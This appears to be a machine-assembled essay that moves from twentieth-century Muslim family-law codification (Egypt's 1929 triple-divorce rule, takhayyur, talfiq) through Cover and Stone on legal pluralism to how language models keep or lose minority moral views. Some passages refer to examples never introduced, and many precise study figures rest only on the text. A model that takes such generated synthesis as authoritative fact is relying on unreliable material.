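When judges revive an old dissent, they usually say that the dissenter read the law correctly, so they don't have to explain why they picked that dissent over others. Lawmakers in several Muslim countries chose more openly when they wrote codes of family law in the twentieth century. They took the opinions they wanted from centuries of recorded disagreement among jurists, including some opinions that almost every jurist had rejected. Historians call this takhayyur ("selection"), a relatively modern term according to a book review from the Middle East Librarians Association.

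Sunni Islamic law developed mainly through four schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. *Modernizing Muslim Family Law* (Abu-Odeh, 2004) explains that from the tenth century to the nineteenth, jurists and judges worked mostly within the doctrine of their own school. A ruler might favour one school but still let followers of the others use their own. Jurists also weighed competing opinions against one another, a practice known as tarjih. Makhlouf's *Continuity and Change of Traditional Islamic Law in Modern Times* describes it as a fundamental instrument of traditional legal work. A judge normally applied the opinion his school preferred, but the other opinions stayed in the books.

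Ordinary believers had more freedom than judges. *Dilemma of applying Islamic sharia'a through takhayur and talfiq principles* (Ahmed, 2016) cites the maxim that a layperson belongs to no school. A merchant could follow one scholar on prayer and another on contracts, as long as he accepted the consequences of each choice, whereas a state that selects an opinion chooses for everyone.

### The Ottoman law of 1917 and Egypt's law of 1929

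The movement to codify family law began with the Ottoman Law of Family Rights of October 1917, according to *The History of Family Law Related Codes in Muslim-Majority Countries* (2024). The Ottomans had favoured the Hanafi school, but the new law also drew on the other schools, and it gave women new rights to divorce. Muslim scholars complained that it violated the sharia, non-Muslims had objections of their own, and the government cancelled it after a year and a half. It remained in use in some of the empire's former territories.

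Egypt reformed its law one topic at a time. According to Welchman's *Egypt* (2004), the dominant Hanafi opinions gave a wife few grounds for asking a court to end her marriage. She could succeed if her husband was unable to consummate it, but if he had gone missing, she had to wait until he would have turned ninety. In 1920 and 1929, Egypt passed laws that used rules from other schools to add grounds such as failure to support her, long absence and serious harm.

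The boldest change in the 1929 law concerned divorce by the husband. A Muslim husband could end his marriage without going to court by pronouncing a formula called the talaq. After a first or second talaq, the wife entered a waiting period, usually three menstrual cycles, during which he could take her back whether or not she agreed. A third talaq ended the marriage at once, and the couple could remarry only after she had married another man and that marriage had ended.

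The Hanafi school, like most Sunni jurists, held that a man who pronounced a triple divorce in one sentence had used all three of his permitted divorces, so he could end his marriage irrevocably in a moment of anger.

The minority source was Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328. He held that several pronouncements of divorce made together count as one. According to a well-known tradition, Muslims had counted them that way until the caliph Umar changed the rule in the 630s. The thesis *Three Divorces at one instance* accordingly divides the history of the dispute at two points, the second year of Umar's reign and the time of Ibn Taymiyya. Ibn Taymiyya's pupil Ibn al-Qayyim regarded Umar's change as a temporary measure for the public good of his day.

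Under the Egyptian law of March 10, 1929, a talaq accompanied by a number, "in word or sign" as Welchman puts it, counted as a single revocable divorce. A third divorce on a separate occasion was still final. The new rule protected wives from losing their marriages to a husband's outburst, but a wife who was glad to be free might have to go back, because the husband alone could choose to resume the marriage during the waiting period.

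The reform had begun with a government bill in 1926. Muhammad Mustafa al-Maraghi, president of Egypt's sharia courts, justified it in a memorandum that Gebril describes in *Recasting al-Siyāsa al-Sharʿiyya in 1920s Egypt*. Al-Maraghi argued that nobody had to follow only the four schools, and that lawmakers could use opinions that jurists considered weak. Where neither a decisive text nor a consensus of scholars settled a question, the ruler could choose whatever served the public benefit.

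Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, a former Grand Mufti (the state's chief religious jurist), replied that this power covered only procedure in difficult court cases, not family law. Other opponents said scholars had reached a consensus that Muslims must keep to the four schools. Some of the bill's supporters answered that nobody could ever establish such a consensus.

Ibn Taymiyya would probably have agreed with al-Muti'i about who should decide. According to Gebril, Ibn Taymiyya held that rulers had no authority to endorse one side of a dispute among jurists and rule out the rest. The government therefore adopted his opinion on divorce by a method he had rejected.

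### The patchwork objection

Critics of the codes complained that lawmakers were assembling a law that no jurist had ever held. Combining parts of different opinions into a new one is called talfiq. Suppose a couple follows the Hanafi school in marrying without the bride's guardian and the Maliki school in making the contract without witnesses. One of the two schools allows each step, but neither would accept the marriage. Ahmed notes that jurists disputed talfiq for this reason, although they widely accepted simple selection.

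The objection applies to the 1929 law's rule on divorce for harm, but not to its triple divorce rule taken alone, since Ibn Taymiyya had held exactly that view. If a wife complained repeatedly of harm but could not prove it, the court appointed two arbitrators, who were to grant a divorce if they blamed the husband or both spouses, or could not tell who was at fault. Egypt left out the second half of the Maliki procedure behind this rule, under which a wife who was wholly or partly at fault could still get a divorce but gave up some or all of her dower (the payment her husband owed her under the marriage contract).

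The Maliki rule let a wife leave an unhappy marriage if she made a payment that depended on her conduct. The Egyptian version required no payment from a wife who shared the blame, but it didn't let a wife who was solely to blame leave by this route. The British scholar Norman Anderson wrote in 1951 that many people considered this a defect, though he found some juristic authority for the shorter version. Egypt added the missing half of the rule in 1979. A selected rule can therefore work badly when lawmakers separate it from another rule that balanced it, and they need to read beyond the opinion they want to notice the problem.

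The legal historian Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim thinks critics exaggerate how new the strategies behind Egypt's codes were, and finds that many had roots in premodern Islamic law. Gebril stresses that the legislature had taken over a choice that jurists used to make. Both can be right, because the state could have gained new authority to use an old technique.

### Why Ibn Taymiyya's opinion won

One possible explanation is that Ibn Taymiyya had the better argument. Early practice supported his view, if the tradition about Umar is correct. He could also point to the purpose of the waiting period, which Abu-Odeh describes as giving the husband time to reconsider and showing whether the wife is pregnant. An instant triple divorce removes the time to reconsider.

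But these arguments had been available for six hundred years, and most jurists had remained unconvinced. Al-Maraghi did not need to show that those jurists were wrong, because in his memorandum he defended the use of weak opinions as such. The law also changed without agreement among scholars. *Casting Off Egyptian Ḥanafism* examines a debate between Ahmad Muhammad Shakir, an Egyptian sharia judge who thought a triple divorce should count as one, and Muhammad Zahid al-Kawthari, a former senior Ottoman religious official who defended the Hanafi rule. The quality of the argument made the opinion defensible, but it cannot explain why the opinion became law in 1929.

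A second explanation is that the opinion fitted principles the community already accepted. This is close to the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of law as integrity, from *Law's Empire* (1986). Dworkin thought judges should interpret the law as if a single community with a consistent set of principles had written all of it. A good interpretation must fit most existing law and show it in its best moral light. He compared judges to novelists who take turns writing chapters of one book, each with some freedom but required to continue the story. He objected to "checkerboard" laws, which split a moral question arbitrarily, for example by allowing abortion only to women born in odd-numbered years.

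The Egyptian law does better on this test than the patchwork objection suggests. It also made a talaq ineffective if the husband was drunk or under duress, or if he used it only as a threat to make someone do something. These provisions and the rule on triple divorce all follow the principle that a man's words should not affect his marriage more than he intended. A law can therefore draw on several schools and still be consistent. The arbitration rule is harder to defend because no obvious principle explains why a wife who was solely at fault should have to stay married when one who shared the blame could leave.

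It is less clear whose principles should count. Al-Muti'i could argue that his community had always left such questions to jurists, and that the bill violated this principle whatever its effect on divorce. Each selection also changes what people regard as established. In 2000 Egypt let a wife obtain khul, a divorce in which she gives up financial claims on her husband, without his consent. Ahmed reports that many lawyers defended the earlier law as more Islamic, although reformers had assembled it by selection too. The new rule had a weaker source than the earlier law. Ahmed traces it to a minority within the Maliki school, but Welchman, citing Oussama Arabi, writes that the Sunni jurists agreed that khul required the husband's consent.

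Dworkin was describing how officials ought to reason, so his theory can't be faulted for failing to explain the date. Political change, the third account, explains it more easily. In 1882, a few months after the British occupation began, Egypt set up national courts that left the sharia courts with little except family matters and religious endowments. Lord Cromer, who governed Egypt for Britain, wanted to abolish the sharia courts. A constitution followed in 1923 and created a legislature that could make one rule for everybody. That December, Cairo's college for sharia judges began teaching a new subject on Islamic government. Abd al-Wahhab Khallaf, who taught it, argued that the state could pass family laws for the public benefit even where they departed from the schools of law.

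According to Abu-Odeh, the government looked for an Islamic source because reformers had to persuade a suspicious religious public that they were not abolishing Islamic family law. Egypt had already replaced Islamic law with European law in most other fields, so family law had become the last symbol of the old system. Adopting Ibn Taymiyya's opinion let the government change the rule without importing one from France.

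Political change does not explain why this opinion won while other reforms failed. The 1926 bill would also have required a married man to get a judge's permission before taking another wife, but that clause did not become law in 1929. Fifty years later, President Anwar Sadat decreed that a husband who took a second wife without the first one's consent had harmed her, which entitled her to seek a divorce. Critics replied that something Islamic law permits cannot in itself be a harm, and the law was gone by 1985. This suggests that a reform was safer with a recorded opinion behind it, but the evidence is weak because Sadat had bypassed parliament and opponents associated the law with his unpopular wife and his peace agreement with Israel. Tunisia went much further than Egypt and wrote the language of equality into its family code.

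In Egypt, politics best explains why lawmakers looked for a minority opinion and why they could impose it. The record mattered because it contained a respectable one. Krishnakumar found that American justices mostly began to praise the *Lochner* dissent after the doctrine had fallen, which also suggests that political change often comes first.

### Robert Cover on courts that kill law

Egypt's choice created a problem for people who still believed in the old rule. If a Hanafi husband changed his mind after a triple divorce in 1930, the court would consider the marriage intact. His wife might still believe that it had ended irrevocably and that living with him would be a sin. Valid legal opinions would support both the court and the wife.

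The American law professor Robert Cover wrote about conflicts like this in "Nomos and Narrative" (1983). *Nomos* is Greek for law, but Cover used it to mean the whole moral world in which a group lives. In *Violence and the Word* (1986), he quotes his earlier description of it as "a normative universe" held together by "interpretive commitments". Rules are only part of such a world. As Theopolis Institute's *Nomos and Narrative* (2024) explains, Cover thought that no set of legal institutions exists apart from the stories that give it meaning. One of his examples was the biblical rule that a father must respect the rights of his firstborn son. In Genesis, younger sons, including Isaac, Jacob and Joseph, repeatedly take the elder's place, so someone who knows only the rule will miss how uncertain the firstborn's position was.

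Cover thought that communities constantly create legal meaning, and more of it than a state can tolerate. Before the American Civil War, for example, some abolitionists read the Constitution as already prohibiting slavery. Judges then have to declare one reading to be the law and suppress the others, which Cover called "jurispathic", or law-killing, work. He thought the problem courts face is usually too much law, rather than unclear law, as lawyers tend to assume.

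Cover thought judges could sometimes override a religious community's law, but that they should commit themselves to a constitutional principle when they did. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal of tax exemption to a Christian university that banned interracial dating. Cover disliked the Court's reliance on the tax agency's authority and public policy. He thought it should have committed itself to the principle that the state may not subsidise racism. He argued that Black Americans deserved that commitment and that religious groups deserved protection from mere administrative decisions.

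Critics have complained that Cover never made clear what counts as a nomos or where one ends and another begins. *Nomos, Conflict, and the Tragedy of Adjudication* defends his work as a full theory of law, but concedes that few people have tried to develop it systematically. Alder, in *Robert Cover's 'Nomos and Narrative'*, objects that on Cover's own premise a person can judge one community's nomos only from inside another, so a court has no neutral position from which to choose between them. If Alder is right, al-Maraghi's "public benefit" could not settle his argument with al-Muti'i, because they disagreed about what the public benefit was and who was qualified to recognise it.

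Cover's metaphor of killing is too strong for a legal tradition that preserves its texts, although a court can still end a way of life while the texts survive. Egyptian courts stopped applying the Hanafi rule on triple divorce, but anyone could still read it, and Hanafi law continued to govern questions that the new statutes did not cover. Published dissents likewise preserve a losing interpretation in the same volume as the judgment that rejected it.

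### Suzanne Last Stone on rabbinic law as a model

Many American scholars thought rabbinic law tolerated more of the rival meanings that courts may suppress. *In Pursuit of the Counter-Text* (Stone 1993) traces the trend towards this view to Cover's article. These scholars described a system that rested on obligations its members had accepted voluntarily instead of on state power, and that stayed coherent while people interpreted and practised the law in different ways. They thought it had solved problems that American law still faced.

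Stone reread the Jewish sources and argued that the scholars had left out what made this tolerance possible. Jewish law is religious law, so its interpreters and the people who obey it all have a relationship to God, which affects how they deal with one another. Belief in the divine allows Jewish law to both express an ideal and keep political order. She concluded that no secular theory of justice could readily play the same part in American law.

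The story of the heavenly voice illustrates her point. A follower of Beit Shammai could hear that the law was against him and still believe that his school's words were those of the living God. When an American justice loses, the majority tells him that he has misread the Constitution, and no higher authority affirms his reading as well. The scholars' account also omits some rabbinic coercion, such as the bans on Akavia ben Mahalalel and Rabbi Eliezer.

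Egypt offers some support for Stone from another religious tradition. Muslim jurists had accepted several schools for centuries, each trying to work out what God required. Khallaf, who wanted a modern state to make the law, called this variety "legislation chaos". Egypt allowed its recognised non-Muslim communities different family laws, but for the Muslim majority, reformers drew on the various old opinions to write a single rule.

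Stone's criticism applies most strongly to anyone who wants secular judges to treat competing interpretations as equally valid. It is not an argument against publishing dissents, which only requires judges to admit they may be wrong. She was not hostile to the scholars' wider interests. Years later, in *Saiman's Halakhah*, she wrote that American scholars had celebrated law as a part of culture "for all too brief a time".

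### What the record can tell a later reader

A record often shows how earlier jurists judged an opinion. Rabbi Judah wanted rejected rulings written down so that people could recognise them as rejected, and Muslim jurists marked some opinions as weak. Such labels usefully show later readers that an opinion lost, but not whether it should have. Al-Maraghi knew that scholars considered some of his sources weak but argued that he could use them anyway.

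An author's reputation is no better a guide. In the book where he treats Umar's divorce rule as temporary, Ibn al-Qayyim also allows a judge to use physical force to make a defendant confess. Later jurists took up that idea as well, including Ibn Farhun, a fourteenth-century Maliki, who recommended force against people notorious for the crime in question. A reader looking for neglected opinions in Ibn al-Qayyim's book would have found one that softened the law of divorce and another that permitted torture.

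A record is most helpful when it gives the reason for a ruling, especially if the reason depends on facts that might change. If Umar made triple divorces final because of conditions in the 630s, a later reader can ask whether those conditions still hold. But someone has to judge whether they do, and that person may have wanted a different rule from the start. Al-Maraghi's committee and al-Muti'i both cited Ibn al-Qayyim, the committee to show that the state could change the law of divorce and al-Muti'i to show that it could not.

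## What minority views a language model takes in from its training text

A reader can look up Ibn Taymiyya's opinion on divorce in a book and find it under his name. A language model can't look up opinions this way, because it usually keeps neither the text it learned from nor a record of who wrote it. It can therefore retain little of a minority view even when that view was in its training text.

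### Getting into the corpus

A language model can learn a minority view from its training text only if someone published the view, a library or website kept it, and the developers collected it. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men should not be a crime, but it was not published in full until 1978. A model trained on every book printed before 1930 would have learned nothing from it.

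*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Kocur assembled a training corpus of Polish text printed between 1800 and 1918 and used it to train three small language models. Nearly four-fifths of the text comes from one digital library, and 94 per cent of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Poland's National Library holds the best newspapers of the period, but its server refused access while Kocur was collecting text, so the corpus contains nothing from it. A view that appeared mainly in those newspapers had little chance of reaching the models.

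A filter can remove opinions from training text even if it was designed for another purpose. To check that a file was in Polish, Kocur required at least 3 per cent of its words to be very common Polish ones. A threshold of 5 per cent would have removed 373 files, including a major encyclopedia that Kocur considers the densest available source of what Poles of the time knew.

Scanning also damages the text. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages by hand and had to give up on nine, mostly because the software had mixed up neighbouring columns or articles. A model might still learn period vocabulary from such a page, but it could hardly learn an argument that breaks off mid-sentence.

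How often a view appears also matters. An academic who tested Talkie-1930, a model trained on English text from before 1930, could get it to write verse in an eighteenth-century manner but not in a much older one. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* attributes this to scarce training text. Repetition helps, especially in larger models. Kocur's models each went through the corpus twice, and the largest had the biggest gap between how well it predicted text it had seen and text it had not. Such a gap is the usual sign that a model has memorised some of its training text. The number of appearances needed depends on the model's size and on how much similar writing surrounds the view.

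### Reasons and passing mentions

Suppose a corpus contains two texts about vegetarians from around 1900. In a novel, the host complains that a guest is one of those cranks who won't touch mutton. In a pamphlet, a vegetarian spends ten pages arguing that animals suffer as we do and that nobody needs to eat them. To predict the novel, a model has to associate refusing meat with being a crank, while predicting the pamphlet requires it to make each step of the argument probable given the earlier ones.

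A passing mention can teach a model that a view exists and what people thought of those who held it, but only a text that gives reasons offers much practice in defending the view. This follows from how training works, though it leaves open how many such texts are needed. Opponents often describe minority views at length, and a corpus may contain more of their summaries than of the original arguments. A model trained on it might recognise the view easily but produce only a caricature when asked to argue for it. Such a corpus would preserve the view much as Rabbi Judah in the Mishnah wanted, so that people could recognise it and reject it.

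### Moral concerns inside base models

In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these five kinds of concern inside seven base models and the post-trained version of each. The models had 7 to 70 billion weights.

They started with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a set about breaches of ordinary convention, which are odd but not immoral. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Yu and colleagues recorded its internal state at each layer when it reached the end of a scenario. They then subtracted one average from another:

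v = (mean state for care scenarios − mean state for the other scenarios), scaled to length 1

The result is a direction v inside the model that points towards care. To score a new text, the researchers measured how far the model's internal state h for that text lies along v, using the product v · h. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that hadn't been used to make the directions.

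In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher along the matching direction than comparison posts did, by 0.16 to 0.71 of a standard deviation. The signal was clearest overall for authority and weakest for loyalty. Some of the gaps are small. At the reported minimum, a labelled post outscores a comparison post more than 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. But because these are base models, any structure they contain must come from pre-training.

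Post-training changed this structure differently across models. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. All five gaps shrank by 0.09 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the largest Llama model hardly changed.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of v to the model's internal state while it answered a moral questionnaire. The answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In the Qwen models, adding the same amount had two to four times more effect before post-training than after, but in Llama-3.1-8B it had more than three times as much effect after post-training as before. Post-training can therefore preserve a moral concern while changing how easily researchers can bring it out.

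These results are about kinds of moral concern, whereas a minority view is a position on a particular question. Opponents in a dispute often appeal to the same foundation. In *Plessy*, both sides argued about equal treatment. Harlan thought Louisiana's railway law degraded Black passengers, while Justice Brown held that separating the races did not imply that either was inferior. A model could have a clear direction for fairness and still be unable to reproduce Harlan's argument. To look for minority views with this method, researchers would need to build the directions from texts on opposite sides of one dispute.

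### Tracing moral answers to documents

Historians can show that a court used an old dissent by pointing to a citation. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a search of its training text, which is possible only if the developers have published it. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training text for its OLMo models, and a tool called OLMoTrace finds passages in it that match a model's answer word for word.

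Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave moral questions to OLMo 2 and compared 26,382 of its English answers with its training text. Of the documents with matching passages, 96.4 per cent came from pre-training, 2.8 per cent from post-training and the rest from a stage in between. Only about 3.1 per cent of the words in the answers were part of a verbatim match. Right and wrong answers overlapped with the training text to almost the same degree, so the model doesn't seem to have got questions right by memorising the answers.

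The 96.4 per cent figure is limited evidence of which training stage shaped the answers most. Pre-training uses vastly more text than the later stages, so most matches would come from it even if post-training had more influence. Farid and colleagues also state that a match does not show that a document caused an answer. A low rate of copying is limited evidence too, because a search for identical wording would miss an argument that the model took from one obscure pamphlet and reworded.

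A comparison of six languages shows that a view common in the world can be rare in a corpus. Researchers tested 13 models on dilemmas that people had judged in their own languages, and scored how well the models' choices matched the majority's, with 1 as a perfect score. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Developers train most models mainly on English, so a judgement that most Hindi speakers share may be a minority view in the training text. The models are probably also worse at understanding Hindi, which would lower the score even if they had learned Hindi speakers' values perfectly.

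### Lighthouse keepers

A model does not always express a view about as often as its training text does, as an example from fiction shows. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers to write a story, without giving a subject, and collected 20,000 results. Half of the stories had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. A list of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker", matched 88.3 per cent of the stories.

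The name Elias is about 900 times more frequent in the models' stories than in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. One of the four models belongs to the OLMo family, so Hamilton and Mimno could look through the training text of OLMo 3 for the source. The 11 words were rare in the pre-training text. The post-training text included 78,958 stories, many of them fan fiction or adult material, and only 3,053 of them, just under 4 per cent, contained any of the words.

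The share rose over the steps of post-training, from 3.0 per cent in the examples for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0 per cent among the preferred answers in a step that teaches the model to favour one answer over another, and 10.9 per cent in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, leaving lighthouse keepers, but they did not test this.

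Under the idealised formula for post-training, raising a type of story from 4 per cent to 88 per cent does not require an enormous reward. It takes an advantage of about 5.2β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

The mechanism behind the lighthouse stories could also apply to moral opinions. A moral view that is rare in the training text could become a model's usual answer if it suits what post-training rewards, and a common view could almost disappear from its answers. The experiment measured only what the models write when nobody specifies a subject, so a view's frequency in the training text may still matter a great deal for whether a model can produce it on request.

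### ProgressGym and models trained only on old text

If a current model argues well for Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), it may have learned the argument from people who wrote after his view had won. Today's writing about *Plessy* is full of praise for Harlan. To find out what a model can learn from the losing side's own record, researchers need a model trained without that later writing.

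In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to model the values of the past. They worried that AI systems would entrench today's moral mistakes, and wanted methods that could learn from history how values change. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they took two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model, and trained them further on texts from that century alone. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. A questionnaire measures each model's values on 19 scales, and the challenge for other researchers is to write algorithms that track or predict how these values change from one century to the next.

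Llama 3 had already been trained on modern books and websites, and further training on eighteenth-century text does not reliably remove what it learned from them. ProgressGym also scores predictions by how close they come to the values of later centuries, so it counts whatever came later as progress. This assumption is risky because later changes can be reversed, as when the law on the president's power to fire officials changed direction in 1935 and changed back in 2026.

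Other projects have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. This deals with the first problem, whereas telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1900 does not. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie-1930 in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913.

| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Training text | Known leakage |
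|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion words and word fragments of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | Correctly named the US president in 1936 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion, almost all from books in Harvard's library | Recalled the founding of Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 47, 107 and 349 million | 1918 | 6.7 billion, mostly from periodicals | Between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the text is later |

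Leakage means that text from after the cutoff got into the training data. TypewriterLM's leakage came partly from library catalogues, which may date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter. The Civil Rights Act is close to the worst possible leak for a study of minority views, because it shows how one of the disputes was later decided, which the training text is supposed to leave out.

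Luo and colleagues measured leakage with 1,744 questions about historical events. The chat version of Talkie gave correct information about 0.9 per cent of the events after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM about 0.6 per cent at most. For events before their cutoffs, the figures were only 53 per cent for Talkie and about 20 per cent for TypewriterLM. A model that can't recall most of what it was meant to learn will probably also fail to recall much of what leaked. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked events, because someone has to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them.

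Kocur instead measured how improbable a word is under each model. The two larger Polish models needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode words such as "television" and "Gestapo" than words from their own period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. When Kocur prompted the largest of the old models to continue a sentence about Poland joining the European Union, it gave the date as 1669 and described a dynastic union.

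Modern values can also enter during post-training, when developers usually rely on examples or feedback from modern models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers that used words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". But a modern model ranked the candidate answers, so modern values may still have affected which ones were kept.

A cutoff also doesn't tie a model to a single date. Res Obscura's tester asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When asked about themselves, most of the characters it produced said they were men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician and journalist. A view Talkie expresses may date from any decade of the nineteenth or early twentieth century, and it most likely comes from the sort of person who got into print.

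### Twelve moral questions for Talkie

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral opinions with those of GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model, using twelve questions adapted from old opinion polls. The questions covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, hitting children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and employing an openly homosexual teacher.

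The researchers turned each question into the start of a sentence. The model completed it with a one-word judgement, then continued from the words "The reason is that". The researchers repeated this 25 times per question and chose a typical answer, usually from the side that came up most often. Talkie completed the sentence about the death penalty for murder with "justifiable", and the one about a marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful". The reason it generated for the second was that differences of race are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

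The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Yakura and colleagues were looking for contested questions and chose some from topics on which opinion had moved a long way, so this result does not mean that moral opinion has reversed on five questions out of six. GPT-5.5 had also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose one.

They then compared Talkie's answers with the oldest available polls. Talkie's answers matched the majority view on five of the eight Gallup questions. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so a mismatch could mean that public opinion had changed since Talkie's texts were written. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the base model or the chat version answered the questions, which matters because modern feedback may have influenced the chat version.

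The answers that the method set aside are the most interesting ones for studying minority views. Yakura and colleagues report that Talkie was divided on euthanasia and on hitting children, so both sides of those disputes must have influenced it. On the other questions, 25 attempts are too few to find a rare opinion reliably. If a model gives a particular verdict once in 100 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent.

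The study mainly examined how talking to Talkie affects people. Of its 240 participants, 121 were assigned to Talkie, and afterwards they thought less highly of the morals of a century ago. In open conversation, some of them pointed out that Talkie supported equality in general but not for particular groups. Many reformers made the same complaint about their own societies. A model that has learned both the general principle and the exceptions has part of what it needs to argue against the exceptions, though the study did not include this task.

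### Antisemitism in the Polish models

Kocur gave two of the Polish models the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the newspapers of the time. The model with 107 million weights described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. The model with 349 million weights produced a passage in the style of a population study, with made-up numbers. The passage gave the number of foreign Jews in Galicia as 700,000 and, a few lines later, the number of all Jews in the province as 82,000.

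The opening already treats Jews as a problem, which makes this kind of writing more likely. To test the larger model without such a prompt, Kocur gave it 2,577 openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. It named one in 320 of the continuations, or about 12 per cent. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If the rest were similar, roughly one in a hundred of all the continuations would be prejudiced. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

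Antisemitism was common in the Polish press of the period, so these results show how a model absorbs a widespread prejudice. Kocur did not ask for the arguments of people who opposed that prejudice, so the results don't show whether the model absorbed those too.

### Votes for women in 1913

Researchers can use models like these to test whether a losing side's arguments survive in a model whose training text ends before the dispute does. Women's suffrage is a good subject for TypewriterLM. In 1913 women could not vote in British parliamentary elections or in most American states, and writers on both sides had been arguing about it for decades. The model would still have some information about the outcome, because New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893. Talkie's texts are unsuitable for this test because they cover the years in which Britain and the United States changed their laws.

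A first step would be to find out whether the model represents the suffragists' position, or only knows that suffragists existed. Researchers could take a reason that supporters gave (women pay taxes, so they should have a say in how the money is spent) and one that opponents gave (a husband's vote already speaks for the household). They would then measure how probable the model finds each reason after an opening by a supporter and after one by an opponent:

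S = [log p(r₊ | c₊) − log p(r₋ | c₊)] − [log p(r₊ | c₋) − log p(r₋ | c₋)]

Here r₊ and r₋ are the supporters' and the opponents' reasons, and c₊ and c₋ are the openings by a supporter and an opponent. Suppose the supporters' reason is four times as probable as the opponents' after a supporter's opening, but only one-eighth as probable after an opponent's. S is then 2 − (−3) = 5 bits. A score near zero would mean that the model does not connect the reasons with the right side. One reason may have been more common in print, which would raise or lower both brackets equally, so subtracting one from the other removes that effect. The reasons should come from pamphlets that were not in the training text, so that the model cannot recite them.

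The next step would be to have the model write the case for suffrage and ask historians whether a suffragist of 1913 would have accepted it. Modern language models would cost less than historians but would be unreliable judges. When Kocur had five of them look for prejudice in the Polish texts, the share they flagged ranged from 6 to 40 per cent. Finally, researchers could collect several hundred answers per question to see which side the model takes when nobody tells it to take one.

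Questions for a model trained on old text would need careful wording. When Yakura and colleagues wrote "for a woman to end a pregnancy", Talkie responded as if it meant giving birth. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in a common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the scores of two modern models fell.

A poor result would also be hard to interpret, because TypewriterLM is a weak model. Its base version correctly answered 27.9 per cent of a set of harder school science questions, and guessing would give about 25 per cent. Researchers should therefore also ask it for the case against women's suffrage. If it could produce neither case, the problem would be its general ability. A good case against suffrage and a poor one in favour would be evidence that the losing side's views had less influence on the model.

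Suffrage was a mass movement with its own newspapers, so even a good result would not show that a model can preserve one person's opinion. Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* would be a harder test. Black newspapers carried much of the early discussion of it, but TypewriterLM was trained almost entirely on books, so the model would have missed most of what Harlan's admirers wrote about him.

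## What post-training does to minority views

Post-training makes some answers more common and others rarer, so a model may lose a minority view it learned from its training text. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much is lost. In one, models trained towards one side of a disagreement could no longer answer for the other side, even under strict instructions. In the other, a model that had stopped sounding partisan still distinguished internally between Republican and Democratic writing.

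### What a reward does to a view's share

The formula for training on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, can also be written

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

As before, p₀ is the base model's probability for answer y to prompt x, and q is the probability after training. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and r is the reward. Dierking and colleagues multiply the reward by β, as in this formula, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Li and Liu divide the reward by β instead.

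*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of 1/β times the average of log(q/p₀) over the new model's answers. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no improvement, so r − (1/β) log(q/p₀) has the same value for every answer. Solving for q gives the formula.

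For two competing views, the formula multiplies the odds of the less rewarded one by exp(−βΔ), where Δ is the gap in reward. The vegan dinner that went from 5 suggestions in 100 to odds of about 380 to 1 against is the case where βΔ equals 3, which leaves a share of about 0.26 per cent. For any view that starts at 5 per cent, the share shrinks quickly as the gap or the pressure grows:

| β × Δ | Share of answers | One answer in about |
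|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 380 |
| 5 | 0.035% | 2,800 |
| 10 | 0.00024% | 420,000 |

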